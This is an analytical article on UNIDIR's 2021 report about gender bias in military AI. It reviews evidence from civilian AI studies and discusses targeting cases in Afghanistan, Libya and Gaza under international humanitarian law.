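# Does Military AI Have Gender? UNIDIR's 2021 report on gender bias in military AI

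## What the report is and what it argues

*Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report by Katherine Chandler, examines how ideas about men and women enter the artificial intelligence (AI) that armed forces use. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published it on 7 December 2021. Chandler argues that a military AI system can pick up a society's assumptions about gender from its data and its makers' choices, and can then apply them while appearing neutral. The resulting harm could range from a recruitment tool that passes over qualified women to a weapon that treats a civilian man as a fighter.

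### Origin and method

UNIDIR is an autonomous institution within the UN, based in Geneva, that does research on disarmament, arms control and international security. It is funded mostly by voluntary donors. According to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2022), the UN's own contribution paid for the Director, one other senior post and a few briefings and events. Canada, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom support the gender and disarmament programme, which produced Chandler's report. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report's views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

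UNIDIR intended the report mainly for diplomats. It published it to support the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single state can keep a sentence out of its conclusions. According to a UNIDIR factsheet (2024), bias in data sets and algorithms had been a topic in these talks since 2019. Military officials also took part in the launch. Gender Champions, a network of senior officials who promote gender equality, announced a panel for the day of publication that included Jane Pinelis, then chief of test and evaluation at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

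Chandler came to the subject from the history of drones. She teaches at Georgetown University, and her first book, *Unmanning*, covers unmanned aircraft from 1936 to 1992, according to her university profile. In a 2022 interview with The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology, she said that "drone" began as a US Navy code name, chosen to suggest an insect-like machine that people could easily control. She concluded from such cases that no machine of this kind acts apart from the people who pay for it, build it, train it and send it out, a view that also runs through the report. She has since become a fellow at UNIDIR, where she is extending the 2021 work to international law and the norms on the use of force.

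Chandler reviewed about ten years of research on gender and machine learning, most of it on civilian products, and reasoned from there to military systems. She worked this way because evidence of bias in civilian AI is easy to find, while research on military AI is scarce. Three short case studies follow the review. One deals with ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs; another with the problem of telling civilians from combatants, using the war in Afghanistan as the example; and the last with an attack drone in Libya in 2020. Chandler ran no experiments for the report, and the case studies contain no new measurements.

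Katherine Chandler applies evidence about civilian AI to military AI on the grounds that the same systems often serve both purposes. In the Good Robot interview she contrasted AI with television, which owed part of its early development to a Navy drone programme, and said that with AI, companies develop the technology first and the military then adopts it. The inference is therefore fairly strong where an armed force buys or adapts a commercial product, such as speech recognition or machine translation. It is weaker where a force trains a model on its own drone footage or intercepted signals, because tests of commercial products give little information about such models. Few people had studied the subject. In March 2024 the researcher Ingvild Bode, quoted in a Biometric Update article on bias in military AI, named the report as the main exception.

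### Machine learning and military AI

Early AI researchers tried to write down the rules of human reasoning and have a computer follow them. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, uses examples instead of written rules. Developers collect many examples, such as photographs, and people label each one ("truck", "person"). A training algorithm then gradually adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then sort new photographs using statistical patterns from the old ones.

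The choice of examples therefore matters. Chandler mentions that the developers of Google Translate relied on the bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament, and that the system improved because of the kind of text as well as the amount. Bias can also enter at any later stage, including training, evaluation, use, and even archiving or disposal. Chandler follows common usage and writes "AI" where a computer scientist would write "machine learning".

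Chandler defines military AI broadly, as applications of AI developed for national security. This covers recruitment, logistics, translation, intelligence and cyber operations as well as weapons. Her glossary defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A *decision-support system* analyses data and suggests a target or a course of action, which a commander accepts or rejects. Chandler argues that leaving the decision to a person gives less protection than it seems to, because operators who trust the software too much may stop questioning it.

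The background to the report is international humanitarian law (IHL) and the UN's Women, Peace and Security agenda. IHL, the law of armed conflict, obliges the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and take precautions before and during an attack. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that unaddressed bias can affect compliance with all of these duties, especially precautions. The Women, Peace and Security agenda is a policy programme that began with Security Council resolution 1325 in 2000. The resolution recognises women's role in preventing conflict and building peace, their rights during and after war, and their particular needs in relief and recovery. Chandler wants states to apply the agenda to military AI, and fears that careless use of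 AI could undo some of what the agenda has achieved.

### Gender bias and statistical bias

The report defines gender as the roles, behaviours, activities and attributes that a given society at a given time considers the norm for women, men, girls and boys, as well as for non-binary or gender-fluid people. It defines gender bias as "the ways in which one gender is privileged over others".

A footnote to this definition makes a distinction that much of the report depends on. In statistics, "bias" means a systematic difference between a sample and the population it represents. Chandler points out that a model can be free of this bias and still have gender bias, because the population itself is unequal. Suppose men make up 85 percent of an army's past recruits, and a developer trains a recruitment model on a sample that is also 85 percent male. The sample matches the records exactly, but if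 the model scores applicants by their likeness to past recruits, it may well rank women lower. A model that reproduced past recruitment more closely would do this more reliably.

The distinction predates Chandler's report. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call the same thing historical bias and stress that it arises even from perfectly measured and sampled data. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so search results showing 5 percent women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) uses the term "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that are accurately recorded in data. Its example of societal bias mixing with statistical bias is arrest data, which measure crime poorly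 if the police arrest people of one race more readily than others.

A better sample corrects statistical bias, but it doesn't help when a model accurately reproduces an unequal world. In that case somebody has to decide which outputs are acceptable, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* warns that there may be no technical solution. Chandler's footnote gives no standard for that decision. This is a gap, and a critic may fairly ask how anyone could show that a system is free of gender bias if an accurate system can still be biased.

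In targeting, the law partly fills the gap. Suppose a district has 10,000 adult men and 10,000 adult women, and 200 of the men and none of the women are fighters. An accurate record of the district would correctly link fighting to men, because every fighter is a man. Yet knowing that an adult is a man raises the chance that he is a fighter only from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the other 98 percent of men are civilians whom IHL protects. A target list that relied on this correlation would consist almost entirely of people who cannot lawfully be attacked.

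### The argument

Chandler first argues that AI systems, which people usually describe as copying human abilities, also each set up a particular kind of person as the normal human. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the US military funded AI research with the long-term aim of "decision support", and the researchers modelled thought as symbolic logic. Feminist critics objected in the 1990s that this separated intelligence from the body. Chandler sees the habit continuing in the greater prestige of logic, games and "hard" data over empathy and persuasion, which many people associate with women. This is a cultural interpretation, and nobody can test it as they would an error rate. A sceptic can reject it and still accept most of the report, because the argument that follows depends only on the narrower claim that the data describe some people better than others.

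Chandler supports that claim with *Invisible Women* (2019), in which Caroline Criado Perez uses hundreds of studies to show that designers and researchers treat men as the default human. Chandler also cites tests of civilian voice recognition, image detection and translation, which worked better for men. The default person is also culturally specific. About 40 percent of the world's population had no internet access when Chandler wrote, and most of those people were women and girls, so data from the internet could hardly represent humanity.

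Training can then turn a judgement made in one war into a pattern that a model repeats elsewhere. Soldiers in one region may have treated age, sex or dress as a sign of who was a fighter, and that may have been a bad judgement even there. Once it is in the training data, a model can repeat it in places where the same clothes mean something else. Leaving gender out of the data does not solve the problem, because other features can stand in for it as proxies. Chandler's examples are uniforms and evidence of weapons. This step of the argument has the firmest technical basis, because such models work by finding and repeating correlations. Developers can retrain a model or test it in a new setting, however, if they know that they need to.

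Finally, mistakes have more serious consequences in military use. Chandler asks the reader to imagine a translation program that assigns "male" to a person of unspecified gender in an intelligence file, a voice-control system that fails to respond to a woman pilot, and an automated relief system with no provisions specific to women and girls. Chandler also raises the case of weapons that select people as targets. All of these examples are hypothetical, so they show how a fault known from civilian systems could cause harm in military use but are not evidence that it has.

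To examine any given system, Chandler borrows three questions from *Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein: who builds the technology, for whom, and with whose interests in mind. As a partial answer to the first, she cites figures that put women at 24 percent of the world's computer scientists and, in 2019, 25 percent of employees in the US defence industry. The question about interests raises a problem that is rare in civilian work on fairness. A bank customer generally benefits when software recognises her correctly, but Chandler observes that in war the people a system must represent accurately are also people it may help to kill. Accuracy protects a civilian only if the system recognises her as a civilian and commanders respect the result.

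Harm to men is as central to the report's argument as harm to women. Traditional ideas of war cast men as fighters, so a model may be less likely to identify civilian men as non-combatants, which Chandler calls a gender bias against men. The same assumption can cause women who fight to be overlooked. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Chandler (2022) warned that facial recognition could make men "hyper-visible as targets" regardless of their actual status, while women of colour might be misrecognised more often.

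That summary also describes how such images persisted in the design of the report's cover. The designers first proposed a blue cyborg with a feminine, faintly sexualised face to represent AI. Chandler objected and asked for military personnel working with technical systems. The next batch showed white, heavily masculine soldiers in layers of gear, slightly reminiscent of the Terminator. She wanted a team of men and women, but time was short and no suitable stock photograph turned up, so she chose the male soldier and hoped that some readers would take the cover as an answer to the question in the title. Stock photographs also record what people have already imagined, so the episode illustrates her point about defaults, though it proves nothing about software.

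### Limits that Chandler admits

Chandler acknowledges in a footnote that non-binary categories of gender raise significant concerns for AI that the report largely does not address, even though its definition of gender includes non-binary people. In 2022 she added children and people with disabilities to the themes she had not developed enough. The omission of children is awkward for a report concerned with how machines identify civilians, and she gives the example of an image recognition system that does not recognise a baby as a person.

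The report's other limit is its timing. In 2021 Chandler judged military AI to be in the initial stages of research and development, which gave regulators a chance to shape it but made it hard to know how people would use untried systems. That judgement was soon out of date. In August 2025 Bruun and Bo wrote that AI in targeting decisions was no longer a future scenario. The same year AutoNorms, a research project on autonomous weapons and international norms, told the UN that operators and intelligence analysts were routinely and increasingly working with networks of AI systems throughout the targeting process.

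## Evidence from tests of civilian AI

The tests of civilian AI that Chandler cites date from 2016 to 2021 and cover products from those years. They are the main support for the claim that data represent some people better than others. The results on faces and on a crime-risk score look well supported in the original papers, but the result on speech did not hold for long.

### Faces

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The two existing collections of test photographs that they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries where women held a large share of the seats, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. In April and May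 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs mislabelled these shares of each group:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy figures, between 87.9 and 93.7 percent, did not show this. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where photo quality was even and the members of parliament varied most in skin type. The pattern was the same, so poor photographs do not explain it. Every error that Microsoft's program made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone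 caused the errors, because darker skin may be associated with facial shapes, or ways of displaying gender, that the training photographs rarely included.

Chandler calls these programs facial recognition, but that term usually means identifying whose face it is. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still match her face to her passport, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to later research. Their result bears most directly on software that sorts people by sex. It probably understates the errors in ordinary use, because they tested official portraits, in which the sitter faces the camera in good light. Chandler also cites a 2021 evaluation in which error rates were lower and the gap had narrowed, though every program tested still did better on men, and darker-skinned women still tended to fare worst.

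### Speech

Chandler reports that a speech-recognition program was 70 percent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. This misstates the original finding. In 2016 the linguist Rachael Tatman checked YouTube's automatic captions on 50 videos by hand. According to the Eticas Foundation, the captions were right for 47 percent of the average woman's words and 60 percent of the average man's, so a man's word was about 28 percent more likely to be captioned correctly. The 70 percent figure comes from a different statistic. Larson, in *Research shows gender bias in Google’s voice recognition*, quoted Tatman as saying that a man picked at random from the sample had an almost 70 percent chance of having better captions than a woman picked at random. With no difference between the sexes, that chance would have been 50 percent.

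The paper that Chandler's report cites, Tatman's *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017), used a larger and better balanced sample, with eight men and eight women from each of five regions (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland). All 80 had filmed themselves reading a list of words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel" and "lawyer". The captions contained more errors for women, especially women from New Zealand and New England. Raising and lowering the pitch of one woman's recording made no clear difference, so pitch did not seem to be the reason. Tatman suspected that the training data contained too few women, but could not check because the system was proprietary.

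The result surprised her, because some earlier studies had found that software understood women better. Google told Larson that in its own tests the error rate had been 10 percent lower for female speakers. Later in 2017, Tatman and Kasten's *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech and found no reliable difference in accuracy between men and women in either, though YouTube's errors varied with dialect and race. Chandler's statement that voice recognition works better for men was therefore too strong even in 2021.

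### Word associations and risk scores

Software that handles text has to turn words into numbers. A *word embedding* gives each word a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". The same arithmetic, starting from "computer programmer", gave "homemaker".

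The famous analogy is partly an artefact. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the standard code could not return any word from the question, so it could never complete "man is to doctor as woman is to..." with "doctor". When they removed the restriction, the two usual methods answered "doctor" and "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues still held that embeddings contain human biases, but thought analogies were a poor way to measure them.

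Another measurement in the 2016 paper avoids the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference between "she" and "he" as a line and calculated where each occupation fell along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end. The twelve most male occupations included captain, warrior and fighter pilot, so a model trained on ordinary news had learned to associate men with fighting without any military data. It is less clear how much this would affect a finished product, because the paper's example, a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's otherwise identical one, is hypothetical.

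COMPAS, by contrast, was in use. It is a commercial score, partly based on a questionnaire, that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. The analysis is best known for finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of white defendants. Chandler draws attention to a less noticed finding that 47.5 percent of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with a high-risk score. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reanalysed the data and found that women reoffended less often than men at every level of predicted risk.

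Because COMPAS treated men and women alike, a given score meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and an official who did not know this would judge her too harshly. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The finding does not extend to the separate score for violent crime, where ProPublica's model shows women as less likely than comparable men to be placed above "low". Still, the case undermines the idea that ignoring gender makes software fair to women.

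### How bias enters a system

ImageNet, the photograph collection in Chandler's first case study, shows how such faults build up before anyone trains a model. Its makers gathered more than 14 million images from the internet and paid pieceworkers to sort them into over 20,000 categories. About 45 percent of the pictures in a widely used version came from the United States, but only 1 percent came from China and 2.1 percent from India, according to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019).

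Labelling added people's prejudices to ImageNet. A 2019 review found "hooker" and "slant eye" among its categories for people, and the maintainers then removed more than 600,000 images and 1,000 labels. Translation added other mistakes. When researchers machine-translated the labels into Arabic, only 66 percent were correct. Chandler gives an example in which these influences combine. Tools trained on ImageNet labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, and a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. The error reflects culture as much as gender, since such models also did worse on images of bridegrooms from Pakistan and India.

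Collecting and labelling data are only part of a system's life cycle. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* identifies seven sources of harm. Chandler's report reprints a diagram of the process from a separate article by Suresh and Guttag. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies the same seven sources to software that identifies people by voice.

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
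|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data accurately record an unequal world | News text links "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | Data contain too few examples of a group | India supplied 2.1 percent of ImageNet's pictures |
| Measurement bias | A recorded feature is a poor stand-in for what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that differ | One COMPAS scale for men and women |
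| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps between groups | Training for overall accuracy at a small group's expense |
| Evaluation bias | The test does not match the people affected | A face benchmark with few darker-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system in an unsuitable way | A judge misreads a risk score |

The source of a bias determines the remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles. She adds photographs of women to the training data, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that scores job candidates and rates women low. He adds more women's records, but nothing changes because the program learns from ratings given by people who underrated women.

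A model can perform poorly on a small group even if its training sample is representative. This is a problem for armed forces because women make up between 0.3 and 20 percent of military personnel in most countries, according to UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet. A representative sample of soldiers' voices or service records would therefore contain few women.

### The figure of 44 percent

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from a 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the University of California, Berkeley. They reported that 59 of 133 AI systems, or 44 percent, showed gender bias, and that 34 of those 59 also showed racial bias. They had collected the 133 systems by tracking public reports of bias, so the list included only systems that somebody had already found biased in some way.

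The figure therefore describes the kinds of bias that people reported. It does not measure how common gender bias is in AI, because only systems with a reported bias could be among the 133. SSIR also breaks down the 59 by type of harm. The most common was poorer service for women and non-binary people, at 70 percent, followed by unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, at 61.5 percent. The breakdown needs caution because no whole number of systems out of 59 gives 61.5 percent.

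Chandler correctly describes the figure as coming from a review of "133 biased AI systems". UNIDIR's factsheet drops the word "biased" and says that 44 percent of 133 AI systems exhibit gender bias, so the figure reads like the rate of gender bias among AI systems in general. EVE Programme's *44% of AIs contain gender bias* makes the same mistake. Diplomats who rely on the factsheet could easily repeat the mistake.

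### Bias in newer language software

Gender bias in language software has changed form since the Google News study. In 2025 Douglas Guilbeault, Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan and Solène Delecourt published a study of how the internet and language models portray men's and women's ages. They examined 1.4 million online images and videos and the output of nine language models, according to the technology site DIGIT. Walsh reports in a University of California article that women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, and that the gap was largest in high-status, well-paid work.

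The researchers also had ChatGPT write and assess nearly 40,000 résumés. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and it gave older men higher ratings. Counting only how many women the software linked with each occupation would miss this difference, because it depends on gender and age together. Some of the models were already old (GPT-2 dates from 2019), so the results do not measure bias in the models of late 2026, but they do show that the problem persisted in models developed after word embeddings.

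### From civilian to military systems

Of Chandler's hypothetical military examples, recruitment has the most support from this evidence. Armies and companies choose among applicants in much the same way, using similar documents and perhaps the same software. SSIR describes a hiring platform, Gild, that ranked programmers partly by the time they spent sharing code online. Women tend to have less time for this because they do more unpaid care work, so this measure lowered their rankings. A military recruiter using such a tool would get the same bias.

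Translation software that turns a sentence with no specified gender into "he said" will make the same error for intelligence analysts who use it. An analyst who reads the original language may notice the error, but a database that stores only the English text will still record the speaker as a man. Developers could avoid much of the danger by having the software mark the gender as unknown.

The example of a woman pilot whose aircraft does not respond to her voice is weaker, because the gap in YouTube's captions did not reappear reliably. A cockpit also has its own microphones, noise and limited set of commands, so a caption test could overstate or understate the problem there. None of the studies of faces, speech or text measures whether an automated relief system would omit the needs of women and girls. Such a failure is plausible, and planners made similar omissions before they had AI.

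Findings about civilian AI plausibly apply more widely to military AI because the two share data and models. Chandler notes that in 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the data behind current AI systems did not represent the world's terrain or its faces. *Gender Shades* examined a set of face photographs that the research agency of the US intelligence services had released for testing recognition software. The set was meant to be geographically diverse, but Buolamwini and Gebru found that 59.4 percent of the people in it were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. A program could do well on that test and still fail on many of the women it was later used on.

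Other differences weaken the inference. A thermal image from a drone shows much less facial detail than a portrait, and software that finds vehicles does not need to classify people by sex. Armed forces may also test a weapon more thoroughly than a company tests a caption service, or less thoroughly if they are in a hurry. Chandler reports that accuracy fell from 97 percent on ImageNet to between 50 and 55 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects that are tipped over, shot from odd angles or partly hidden by clutter. This result does not concern gender, but it means that an error rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, and this applies to the civilian gender gaps as well.

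Fisher (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, found little exchange between research on biased civilian AI and the literature on the ethics of military AI. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, some delegations opposed a reference to gender and racial bias, partly because they said more research was needed. Chandler replied in *AI is Often Biased*, a September 2021 article in the Global Observatory, that the lack of military research was no reason to ignore the risk. This is persuasive as an argument for testing, because the civilian studies show that such faults occur and that overall accuracy can hide them. Those studies do not measure how often a government's own systems fail. Armed forces are in the best position to find that out, since they control access to the systems and the data.

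## Evidence from war: who is taken for a combatant

Chandler's main argument about targeting concerns armed forces' records of their wars. To build software that recognises fighters, an army needs labelled examples of fighters and civilians, and its own past operations are an obvious source. But these records show whom soldiers treated as targets, and some of those people may not have been fighting.

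### Learning from the war in Afghanistan

Chandler writes that gender and age were deciding factors in whether a person in Afghanistan was an acceptable target. She cites a 2014 article by Synne Laastad Dyvik on gender and counterinsurgency there, but gives no figures. A model trained on records of that war would probably learn that people marked as targets were men of military age and people marked as non-combatants were women and children. It would then apply this pattern to everyone, including civilian men.

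Removing gender from the data would not remove the pattern, because proxies for gender, such as head coverings, could reproduce it. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) warn that AI finds patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. Suppose only men ride motorcycles in some district. A model with no data on sex could treat motorcycle riding as a sign of a fighter, and everyone it flagged for that reason would be a man.

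Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the mistake. If soldiers had recorded a dead farmer as a fighter because he was a man of fighting age, and the model also flagged him as a fighter, the test would count that as correct.

The practice of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets is older than AI. Blanchard and Bruun, like Chandler, cite Sarah Shoker's book *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) on this practice. Her research supports the claim that people have made targeting decisions in this way. Chandler describes what would follow if a developer used records of such decisions to build software, but she names no army that has done so. A developer could limit the problem by using only records of people whose role in the war investigators had confirmed, although there might be too few of them to train a model.

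Chandler contrasts Afghanistan with an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, each armed with a spear, to attack balloons. Red balloons stood for enemy fighters and the rest for civilians. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others programmed theirs so aggressively that they burst civilian balloons too. The exercise showed how much depends on the choices of the people in charge, but the balloons' colours already identified the enemy. Where fighters wear no uniform, a cadet who wanted to spare civilians could still kill them if the model misclassified them.

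### An invented example

As in the tests of face software, overall accuracy can conceal errors of this kind. Suppose that a town has 500 men and 500 women, and that 50 of the men and 10 of the women are fighters. An imaginary system flags 92 people as fighters:

| | People in the town | Flagged as fighters | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fighters | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Civilian men | 450 | 45 | 10% |
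| Female fighters | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Civilian women | 490 | 5 | about 1% |

The system correctly classifies 42 combatants and 890 civilians, so its accuracy is 93.2 percent. But it wrongly flags 10 percent of civilian men as combatants, compared with about 1 percent of civilian women, and it misses 80 percent of female combatants.

The accuracy figure is high mainly because most people in the town are civilians. A system that flagged nobody would be slightly more accurate, at 94 percent. Of the 92 people flagged, more than half (50) are civilians, whom the law protects from attack.

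Suppose an officer reviews the list but checks only that each person is a man. This check removes the five civilian women and the two female fighters. All 45 civilian men remain, and the share of civilians on the list falls only from 54 to 53 percent.

Equal error rates alone would not make the system acceptable. If it also wrongly flagged 10 percent of civilian women, it would treat civilian men and women alike but put another 44 civilians on the list.

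### Gendered harms and the law

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, explains how such errors could violate the law of armed conflict. SIPRI reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop in Stockholm where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons and decision-support systems. The report is a legal analysis and includes no measurements of a real system.

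The best-supported harm is that armed forces attack civilian men they take for fighters. Research documents this assumption in targeting decisions made by people, but its transfer to AI remains an inference. SIPRI gives the example of a system trained on data that characterise the enemy as groups of young men with weapons. It could mistake men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, for fighters. Bruun and Bo add that a programmer might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, although migrant workers often use them.

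An attack on such men could breach the principle of distinction. The law does not explicitly forbid armed forces to use identity markers to pick out combatants in a war between states, and some experts think it gives them broad discretion in deciding what a target looks like. SIPRI considers that this discretion does not extend to unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors. Being a man of military age would surely be such a criterion if used alone, since most such men are civilians.

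The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and it may be easier to apply to a biased system. According to SIPRI, an officer breaches this duty by acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further, and nobody needs to prove that the officer meant to harm civilians, because negligence may be enough. Research on bias therefore has legal consequences, because an army that knows of a fault will find it harder to call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

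Software can also harm civilians by failing to detect them. Under the principle of proportionality, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. If the software misses some of the people present, the commander will underestimate that harm. SIPRI's example is a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs. Software could also miss women whose veils or loose clothing hide the outline of the body, if its training images included few people dressed like them. This is an inference from how image recognition works, and SIPRI documents no such case. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related error, in which software that estimates a weapon's effects uses the male body as the standard and misjudges injuries to other people.

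Chandler counts it as a gendered harm when a system overlooks women who fight. SIPRI mentions the possibility but sets it aside, on the grounds that failing to detect a lawful target may be a military problem but poses no humanitarian risk. That is true for the woman, who escapes attack, but less obviously true for the people she goes on to attack, who may include civilians. In either case the harm is inferred, and neither source cites an instance involving AI.

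Disguise is the most speculative of the harms. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image can fool AI. Chandler extrapolates that soldiers could adapt their camouflage so that a system classifies them as civilians, perhaps by exploiting gender bias in the system. If fighters did this by dressing as women, the other side might become more suspicious of all women, and civilian women would lose some of the protection they had from being assumed to be civilians.

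The prohibition of adverse distinction is the rule that comes closest to addressing bias directly. It forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, and it clearly applies to the treatment of prisoners and others in the power of a party to the conflict. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers targeting. If states accepted that it does, a large difference in how often civilian men and women are wrongly targeted could itself be unlawful, unless the army could give an objective and reasonable justification for it.

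### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Chandler's third case study is a drone used in Libya. On 27 March 2020, the UN-recognised government was fighting armed groups allied with the opposition. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones with autonomous target recognition had attacked the opposition's supply convoys and retreating forces. The drone was the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, which explodes close to its target, either under remote control or autonomously. Chandler found it unclear whether anyone was operating it at the time.

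She also found no information about the weapon's machine-learning model. A promotional video shows the weapon exploding in front of a square target, which is far easier to recognise than a fighter in a battle. Nothing indicated that its use had broken the rules of war. Chandler worries that users of such weapons can exploit the uncertainty to deflect criticism.

The case is good evidence of secrecy but does not show gender bias. To find such bias, Chandler would have had to know what the model treated as a target and whom it hit or ignored, and she knew neither. It was not even clear whether the drone chose its own targets.

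### Lavender in Gaza

Reporting on the war in Gaza comes closer to Chandler's concern. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to find people to kill. Meyer (2024) summarised the account for Fortune in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. Unnamed intelligence officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point its list of potential targets reportedly had as many as 37,000 people.

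In an extract from the investigation, reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source described spending only about 20 seconds checking each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake.

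Checking only that a target is male might catch a woman whom the system had flagged in error, but it could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter. In the invented town, this check left every civilian man on the list. If the account is accurate, reviewers treated being male as enough to confirm a target the system had flagged. This is close to what Chandler feared in 2021, except that the assumption about men came from the people who reviewed the list, whether or not it was also present in the software.

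The Israeli military disputes the account. In its full reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. It also said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its data-processing tools had reduced harm to bystanders and made targeting more accurate.

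Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) gives reason to doubt part of the denial. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The reply about human checks is harder to assess. It sets out what the directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be true if practice fell short of the rules.

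The technique in the presentation is called *positive unlabelled learning*. The developers give an algorithm data on people already suspected of belonging to an armed group and on a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm looks for characteristics that distinguish the suspects and then searches the population for others who share them. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 suggests these characteristics might be social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, or frequent changes of phone or address.

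None of these characteristics mentions gender, but some could act as proxies for it. If nearly all the known suspects were men, and men in Gaza mostly socialised and exchanged messages with other men, scoring people by their contacts would give high scores mainly to men. This is an inference, since Human Rights Watch says that nobody without access to the system can fully know which data raise a person's score. Human Rights Watch also could not document when or where the military used the system.

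Meyer reported that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set, not in malfunctioning machines. Even so, a rule that reviewers need only confirm a target's sex would be biased, and fast software would let them apply it to many more people.

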